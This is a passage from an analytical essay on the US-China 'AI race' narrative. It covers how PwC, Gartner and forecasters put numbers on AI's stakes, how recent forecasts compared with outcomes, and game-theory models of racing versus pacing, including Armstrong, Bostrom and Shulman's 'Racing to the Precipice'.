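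Some of the people behind the chip controls had become interested in the subject because they worried about catastrophic AI. They won the policy by arguing that the US had to compete with China, and might never have won it by arguing about catastrophe alone. But they could not stop others from using the same argument, and the next administration used it to justify selling the chips.

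## How consultancies, forecasters and rankings put a number on the stakes

Politicians who talk about winning the AI race rarely say how much winning would be worth, but consultancies publish estimates. In June 2017, a month before China issued its AI plan, the consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. Rankings add numbers that show which companies and countries are ahead. The organisations that produce these numbers sell judgements about the future, and some of their customers doubt those judgements.

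### The business of expectations

Pollock and Williams, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, call such firms "promissory organisations", intermediaries that routinely make claims about the future and so help to shape the market they describe. In *The business of expectations* (2010), they studied Gartner, the largest firm of its kind in information technology, whose analysts advise organisations on what to buy.

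One of them spent almost a year observing an English council, which they call Melchester, as it bought a system for managing its dealings with the public. The council liked a small supplier that nobody there had heard of, so it asked Gartner for an opinion. An analyst replied that two American colleagues did not know the supplier either, and that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier protested that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the fact that Gartner had not heard of it. But some of the procurement team had turned against the supplier and gathered support for rejecting it, and the council soon rejected it.

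Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, scores technology suppliers on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute", then puts each in one of four boxes: leader, challenger, visionary or niche player. Much of the evidence comes from conversations. At one conference, an analyst told an IT manager that another customer of a certain supplier was £2 million over budget before installation had begun. The manager blamed the customer's inexperience, and the two argued about it. An analyst said each document then goes through at least two peer reviewers and a senior colleague, and that up to 17 people may "kick it to bits" if it is controversial.

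Suppliers complain that the rankings are biased. One manager wrote that his company had refuted every sentence of an analyst's comments, and that this had only made the analyst more hostile. Suppliers still have to court the analysts, because a poor ranking can lose them business.

Pollock and Williams attribute the chart's influence to how Gartner changed software buying. Its analysts taught customers to ask less about whether the software does the job and more about whether the supplier has a vision and will still be around next year. Gartner also sells a measure of those qualities, which *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* describes as more or less intangible and which are therefore hard for a buyer to check alone. A buyer with private doubts can also point to the ranking if the purchase goes wrong. Konrad's distinction between what people expect and what they think everyone else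 expects also applies, except that here a company sells the collective expectation.

Such a firm seems to suffer little when its predictions are wrong. At one conference, a Gartner analyst reviewed his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. One was that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked whether this had happened, few people raised their hands, and the audience laughed at the next prediction. He then found something true in each one and moved on. Pollock and Williams call such claims "visions let loose", because the firm neither builds on them nor defends them. They contrast these claims with Gartner's rankings, which the firm defends carefully because they create winners and losers. A forecast for the world economy thirteen years ahead is more like the distance-learning prediction than the rankings, since hardly anyone will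 remember to ask about it.

### Where $15.7 trillion came from

Unlike many forecasters, PwC explained its method in detail. *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) first estimates how much AI raises output per hour. PwC had no data on firms' stock of AI, so it used data on software, databases, computer hardware and machinery from 1997 to 2015 instead, with one country representing each region. A 1% increase in these assets per worker was associated with 0.94% more output per hour in China, 0.51% in the United States, 0.21% in Britain and 0.20% in Spain. The forecast therefore assumes that AI will affect productivity much as these older technologies did.

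They then multiplied these effects by the amount of AI they expected firms to adopt by 2030, including to replace workers. They treated any occupation with a probability of automation above 70% as automated. They had no automation data for China, so they used South Korea's, reasoning that automation would be limited in both countries, though for different reasons.

PwC's specialists used a different method for consumers. With Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, they collected about 300 of "the most attractive applications of AI" and scored each from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how much it would personalise a product, improve its quality or save the customer time. They converted three of these scores into inputs for a model of the world economy with seven regions and seven industries.

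This consumer side contributes $9.1 trillion, more than half of the final figure, and the model does not derive it from the scores alone. Better products make people want to buy more, but incomes limit how much they can. In the model, rising profits attract new firms, competition lowers prices, and people can then buy more. PwC says most of the consumer-side gain comes from this entry of new firms. If AI instead favours a few companies with the most data and computing power, much of the $9.1 trillion may never appear.

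PwC ran three alternative scenarios. The gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion when adoption took ten years longer, and came out at $14.2 trillion and $15.2 trillion in the other two. These results are less reassuring than they look because the scenarios vary the speed and timing of adoption and the value consumers put on quality, but not the use of old computers to represent AI or the entry of new firms. Some of PwC's choices also lower the figure, such as assuming no AI adoption in India, Africa and several other places because it lacked data.

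PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* presents its $15.7 trillion figure as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as a growth forecast. The baseline already includes an average rate of technological progress, and PwC says it is very difficult to separate AI that keeps this progress going from AI that adds to it. Some of the $15.7 trillion may therefore be growth that the baseline already counts.

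Some coverage soon dropped these qualifications. Within weeks, The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) reported that world output "will be 14% higher in 2030", omitting the words "up to" and so turning a maximum into a prediction. PwC was partly responsible, since it called the original report *Sizing the prize* and said the report made a "clear and compelling case for AI investment and development". It also said it was using the research to advise clients on where AI would pay, so it could benefit from a large estimate even if no one there had distorted it.

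The regional results fit a race story even better than the total does. PwC expected AI to raise output by 26.1% in China and 14.5% in North America, and the two together to receive almost 70% of the gain. PwC attributes much of China's advantage to low starting productivity, which leaves more room to catch up, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that China was about to win.

PwC's successor forecast, published in 2025, extended the horizon by five years, to 2035. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035* reports the new headline figure. According to PwC, the modellers took AI out of the baseline this time, which deals with the double counting. In workshops, a scenario planner and other experts described several possible futures, which the modellers then converted into numbers. According to the methodology for PwC's *Value in motion*, they chose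 the high, medium or low end of a range "depending on what was consistent with the qualitative nature of each scenario". Scenario planners often work this way and PwC is open about it, but the top figure therefore shows what an optimistic scenario would be worth and is weak evidence that the scenario will happen.

AI companies now produce such numbers themselves. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, it put its total addressable market at $30 trillion, which *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites as a sign of the company's commercial ambitions. An addressable market is what a company could earn if it won every possible customer, so this figure is an even weaker guide to what will happen than PwC's.

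### How weights decide a ranking

A ranking combines several measurements into one order, and someone has to decide how much each measurement counts. PwC's scores for industries show that changing these weights can change the order even when the scores stay the same. Health and education come first on personalisation and time saved, and tie with manufacturing on quality. With equal weight on all three criteria, transport comes second and manufacturing second to last. If quality gets two thirds of the weight, manufacturing rises to third and transport drops to fourth. If only quality counts, transport is last.

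National AI rankings usually take a weighted average of indicators such as investment, research papers, skilled workers and computing power. Suppose, with invented scores, that one country gets 90 for investment and 50 for research, and another gets 55 and 90. With equal weights, the second country leads by 72.5 to 70. If investment counts for 60%, the first leads by 74 to 69. The correct weight depends on what the ranking is for, so data about the countries can't settle it. Rankings that give more weight to private investment tend to place the United States higher, while those that give more weight to the number of papers or factory robots tend to place China higher. Governments that want to celebrate a lead, or warn that they have lost one, can often find a ranking that supports their message.

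Some forecasts also use rankings as inputs. PwC used the Global Innovation Index to estimate how much of the possible AI adoption each region would complete by 2030. Cornell University, the business school INSEAD and a United Nations agency jointly publish the index, which ranks countries each year. Because the index helped to produce PwC's regional forecast, the two are not independent sources, though they would seem so if an official cited both.

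### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Gartner has published its hype cycle since 1995 (Armour 2017, *More than the Hype*). The chart shows expectations for a technology rising to a peak, collapsing into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbing gently to a plateau where the technology is useful. Each year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies along the curve. Gartner says the method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time", which is an empirical claim that could be false.

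Scholars have found little evidence for Gartner's chart. Rip, van Lente's supervisor, called it a folk theory, meaning that people use it because everyone recognises it, though nobody had researched it systematically. Borup and colleagues thought it too general to account for technologies that develop differently. Pollock and Williams accept these criticisms but dislike the label "folk theory" because it makes the chart sound arbitrary and ignores the work that goes into Gartner's products.

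Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the two ideas that the curve combines, a burst of hype and the S-shaped path along which technologies are supposed to mature. They then compared Gartner's reports from successive years to see whether technologies moved as the curve implies, and found inconsistencies. The curve has a problem even without data, because hype is about what people expect and the S-curve is about what a technology can do, so a single vertical axis cannot measure both.

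The chart is also hard to refute. It has no fixed timescale, so a technology that has been in the trough for fifteen years can still be described as climbing out of it. People remember the technologies that recovered, and the ones that died drop off the chart. Galanos's British interviews suggest that there may be no single level of expectation to plot, since excitement about AI moved from one group to another without a general crash.

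Still, many people conclude from the chart that early expectations of a new technology are too high. AI is now a good test of that conclusion, because forecasters made many numerical predictions in 2024 and 2025.

### The forecasts so far

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take between six and eighteen.

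| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
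| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking, because researchers who had published at the field's top conferences were wrong by almost thirty years. One of the few people who predicted the outcome was Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission that wanted to "win the AI competition". When he made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

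Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also reported his misses. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue may prove too high. A more serious limitation is that most of these measures are tests, and test scores can rise quickly without the skill being useful to anyone.

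AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades the most prominent public predictions, seems to contradict Todd. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The site also counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. That choice explains much of the disagreement with Todd, whose rule of thumb is to expect company leaders' predictions to come true late.

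The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes an unusually fast takeoff, so it is a useful upper bound. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. By Todd's account, it had that company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

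### Capability without much growth

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the American economy would differ without the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Yet the extra investment has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about three quarters of it goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock-market boom brings the effect to about 0.6%.

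Furman estimated the effect of spending on AI, while PwC estimated the effect of using it, so his estimate doesn't test PwC's figure. Furman says only that the signs of higher productivity from using AI are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve reached much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that adoption is growing quickly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in American productivity probably has older causes.

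If AI's contribution is still close to zero at the end of 2026, AI would have to add about 3.4 percentage points to North American growth in each of the next four years to reach PwC's 14.5%. That would be extraordinary, though PwC assumed slow adoption at first and faster adoption later, so a late surge would fit its forecast. PwC also warned that the gains "may not show up directly" in growth figures, so the forecast could be defended after almost any outcome.

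Some forecasters do expect a surge. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

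The forecasters' main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

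The forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Some of the other evidence is Anthropic's account of its own work, and the company was preparing to sell shares at the time. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and admit they may have made errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. They also used the forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, which suggests they were not trying to raise Anthropic's share price. But they warn that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, so a reader who fears China could conclude instead that the industry should not pause.

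### When promises come early

Sociologists of expectations have mostly studied promises that came late or not at all, and much of their vocabulary reflects this. Their theory also covers promises that come true. The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that chips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate. Van Lente argued that it came true because engineers and companies believed it and kept funding the research that fulfilled it. AI may be a similar case on a much larger scale, with $840 billion a year going into data centres because investors expect the models to improve.

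The forecasting record complicates the idea that the prophecy of rapid progress was self-fulfilling. Most superforecasters, AI researchers and members of the public did not expect progress this fast, and it happened anyway. If the prophecy was self-fulfilling, only the people who controlled the money had to believe it. Alternatively, company leaders may have been accurate only because they could see results before publication. The forecasts cannot separate these explanations, because the people with the best information were also the people spending the money.

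The certainty trough, the idea that insiders doubt results because they know how those results came about, also looks different. Many AI researchers were wrong to doubt, and the executives, who had the most to gain from confidence, came closer to the truth.

Early success removes a check that earlier promises faced. When researchers deliver what they promised in mathematics or programming, funders have good reason to pay for the next round, even though the economic gains that justified much of the spending have hardly appeared. Success also lends authority to untested claims. Executives who were nearly right about benchmarks may be wrong about productivity, and neither kind of forecast is evidence about whether the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. That claim has no track record by which to judge it.

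The record supports taking forecasts of AI capability more seriously when planning for risks. An official who assumed in 2024 that company leaders were exaggerating, and planned safety testing around the median AI researcher's forecast, would have prepared for far weaker systems than those that arrived.

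## Whether there is a race, and how belief in one can create it

People who say there is an AI race may mean that companies are competing, that the United States and China are competing, that both countries are trying to build human-level AI first, or that whoever builds it first will stay ahead for good. Speakers often give evidence for one of these claims and draw conclusions from another. In a set of slides from 2019 (*AGI*), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has criticised race talk for most of a decade, distinguished existing contests over researchers, markets and military uses from a race to AGI that might begin once people thought AGI was near. The words "Beliefs matter" appear in the notes on that later race.

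### Companies and countries

Competition between companies is easy to show. When Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes why pacing is hard. Each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, and this reasoning applies whether or not the rival is Chinese.

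Chinese companies are under similar pressure from one another. Lin (2026) calls their competition brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, and in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens in China. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said that a Chinese food-delivery company had just released a model close to the best open ones in the world, trained on 50,000 Huawei chips. All these firms would be in a hurry even if no government cared about AI, so fast progress is weak evidence of a race between countries.

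The two governments are rivals too, but their rivalry is not much like the nuclear arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that it lacks the secrecy and the tight control of technology. Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many of their best models, and American companies can download them. According to Graylin, Chinese officials scolded DeepSeek's founder for giving away such a good model, then relented when the rest of the world liked it.

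### How far behind China is

The American lead is small in model capabilities but large in computing power. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage on a test doesn't convert into months, and a Chinese state newspaper has an incentive to report a small gap.

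The American lead is probably longer than Raschka's figure, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only for as long as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. That would allow a slowdown of about three months by Raschka's measure and about twice that by Epoch AI's measure of hacking skill.

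The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Comparing two data centres isn't enough to compare two countries, but Graylin's rough spending figures also show a large gap, with over a trillion dollars a year in the United States against $50 billion to $80 billion in China.

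Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Graylin concludes nearly the opposite, that Americans are spending ten or more times as much for a lead of a few weeks or months. A country that stays within months of the leader with a small fraction of its computing power is probably learning a good deal from the leader, which bears on whether any lead can last.

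### Is China trying to reach AGI first?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly argues against the story that China is racing America to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to gain lasting dominance. He does not deny that the countries compete, but he writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

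His evidence is mainly about what the Chinese government funds and asks for. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and that its leaders had not made it a national target. The government's AI+ Initiative aims to get AI into ordinary firms, and the country showed no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. Graylin describes targets for AI to reach 70% and later 90% of industry. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for carrying out AI+ across the economy, but also for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, partly because of what Beijing wants and partly because of limits on what they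 can buy.

Official documents are reasonable evidence of where public money goes, but they would not reveal a secret programme, and the government may have changed its policy since 2025. Evidence from the laboratories is a stronger challenge. The chief executive of Alibaba has said that AGI is the company's primary objective. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that by November the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Graylin's estimate that only one or two Chinese laboratories think as Silicon Valley does looks out of date,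 or at least too low.

In the same month *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems that threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. Someone in Beijing evidently takes very powerful AI seriously. An official who fears such a system may want to avoid building it or to build it first, and the article is consistent with either.

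Some argue that the race is real even if China has no Manhattan Project for AGI. Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI will shape its rules, that democracies must therefore lead, and that they could squander their present advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, predicts that the race will intensify as part of the wider rivalry between the United States and China. On this view, if Chinese companies can build AGI, their government will soon want it, even if officials do not say so now.

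I'd put the balance this way: -

 companies in both countries are now trying to build AGI, and nobody has yet shown that the Chinese government is trying to get there first.

### Would a lead last?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the steps behind the claim that the winner stays ahead. First, AI becomes good enough to do AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so even a small lead grows. That country turns its lead into weapons and defences that no one else can match, and uses them to stop every rival programme.

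Whether America's lead grows depends partly on how much AI also speeds up Chinese research, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose America is three months ahead and AI speeds up its research by a factor of 1.7, the AI Futures Project's estimate. If Chinese research gets no such help, the lead grows by 0.7 months every month and reaches 11.4 months after a year. If Chinese laboratories get the same help from their own models, the lead stays at three months, and if they can also copy American work, it shrinks.

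Contributors to Lawfare argue that developers quickly copy, distil (train a model on another's answers) and reverse-engineer one another's AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The record so far supports them. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. At the end of 2026, a Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind. But no laboratory has yet fully automated its research, so the most important step in the chain remains untested.

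The later steps have problems too. Graylin doubts that intelligence alone brings mastery, since even a brilliant system needs data and slow experiments in the physical world. Bauschard points out that drones need minerals, factories and engineers as well as software, and asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what happens if a country wins by a year or two and then stands by while the loser catches up. The Lowy Institute writes that being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second or third made as much difference in the Cold War.

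Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that a lasting lead could become possible at some point, but he objects to treating it as established. The claim of a lasting lead also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Bauschard finds this assumption odd coming from Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but expects China's systems to obey China.

### A game for two countries

Belief in a race can produce one even if neither side wanted it. Suppose two countries each choose to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and both countries face the same ones.

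| Payoff to a country | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Two rival countries both do best if they both pace themselves. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would too.

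How sure does it need to be? Let *q* be the chance that the rival paces. Pacing is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pacing is better if

4*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* > 2/3.

Officials who think there is an 80% chance that the rival will pace should pace, because the expected payoff is 3.2, compared with 2.8 for racing. If speeches and newspaper articles lower their estimate to 60%, they should race, because racing now has an expected payoff of 2.6 and pacing 2.4, even though the technology, the prize and the rival's intentions have not changed. When the rival sees them racing, it lowers its own estimate and races as well. Each side then gets 2 instead of 4, and can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

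A race narrative can also change how much people think winning is worth. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. Pacing would be better only if 4*q* > 2 + 3*q*, which requires *q* to exceed 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, racing is always better. Even a country certain that its rival would pace would race, to get 5 rather than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players follow their own interests and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

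Smaller changes in the payoffs matter too. If the payoff for racing alone is 3.5, a country needs to be 80% sure that its rival will pace, instead of 67%, before it will pace too. If that payoff is 4 or more, no degree of confidence is enough. Lowering the payoff for being left behind from 0 to −2 also raises the required confidence to 80%, but however bad defeat becomes, a country that is sure enough of its rival will still pace.

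The claim that "China is racing" changes what a country believes about its rival, while the claim that "whoever wins AI wins" changes what it expects to gain by racing. Inspections and open communication can restore trust in the assurance game. They are not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains by racing even if it trusts its rival completely, so an agreement needs penalties or a less tempting prize.

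But fear of AI itself makes racing alone less attractive, because a race could end in disaster. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from experts in both countries and found similar worries about intelligence explosions and systems that escape control. They looked for people who acknowledged such risks, so their findings show that the worry exists in both countries but not how common it is.

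More elaborate models keep this structure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between developers who either always take precautions or never do. If everyone is careful, each can expect 59 points. A lone careless developer can expect 121.6 if it escapes disaster. Carelessness therefore gives a higher expected score against careful rivals until the chance of disaster exceeds about 51.5%, and against careless rivals until it reaches about 92%. Between those figures, no developer gains by being the only one to switch, whether everyone is careful or everyone is careless, so the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other.

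In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies continuously choose their speed while watching each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a company that pushes capabilities beyond it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when the risk is low and pace themselves out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Faster safety research and more patience favour pacing, while secrecy makes it harder, since a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

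### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current rivalry. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

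A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Race talk would raise *e* by persuading each side that the other's victory would be a catastrophe.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it wins one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and those wins are now more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

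*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* set at 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the least capable to the most capable. The chance of disaster is then:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

The technology is the same in every row, so greater hostility alone takes two teams from perfect safety to an even chance of disaster. A higher *μ* reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

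Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes disaster more likely in their model. For two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once they know their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they know everyone's. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness because the companies in their model can respond to what they see. In Armstrong's model each team chooses only once, so knowing about a rival can frighten a team but can't help it cooperate.

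The model is a weak guide to how dangerous the present contest is. Every team in it has the same enmity and none can form agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. The model also assumes that the first AI will be transformative, which is close to the disputed claim about a lasting advantage. Enmity in the model cannot exceed 1, while some race talk goes further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits.

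No one has measured enmity, either. The model can plausibly be read to imply that talk of a race raises enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test this.

### The warning of 2018

In November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the race narrative and an actual race were separate dangers. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

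Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper shared a best-paper award, but race rhetoric kept growing. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a later study of anti-Chinese racial themes in race talk, describes the phrase "AI arms race" as increasingly prominent over five years despite such warnings. Politicians and executives now cite the race in answer to questions about safety, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. It is harder to show whether this rhetoric has made developers less careful, because companies competing for customers would cut some corners without it.

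Talk of a race can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a loop in which governments invest in AI for fear of missing out, and the resulting race narrative makes everyone more anxious. A collection of Cambridge essays, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, attributes the framing's power more to this loop than to its accuracy. In the two-player game, the loop corresponds to *q* falling on both sides. The supposed missile gap of the 1950s was an earlier false belief about a rival that drove real decisions.

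Race talk could also provoke China to act preemptively, which would be worse than a race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that if China takes the threat of Western dominance seriously, it may act before the threat arrives. Bauschard makes the same point about a large American lead, which Beijing would see as leaving it little time to act. This complicates the argument that a bigger lead improves safety, because a longer lead gives America more time for precautions but also gives China more reason to prevent it from using that time.

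Graylin's account of DeepSeek is the best evidence that American policy helped create the rival officials feared. DeepSeek's founder recruited excellent graduates partly because the United States had made it hard for them to come, and the company developed cheaper methods because it could not buy the best American chips. But these were effects of chip and visa restrictions, which officials might have imposed without any talk of a race. ChatGPT also gave Chinese laboratories a simpler reason to pursue AGI after 2022 by showing how much money and attention the approach could attract.

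In public, Chinese officials mostly argue against racing. If American belief in a race were strongly pushing their government to race, they would by now be citing American racing as a reason to hurry or to drop safeguards. After Amodei's essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Such statements commit the government to nothing, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to slow down.

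The conflict that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared has not happened. In November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Trump had made his "whoever wins AI wins" remark only two months earlier, so leaders can apparently still expect mutual restraint after a good deal of race talk, at least when they meet.

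## Earlier races and hype cycles, and what they did to policy

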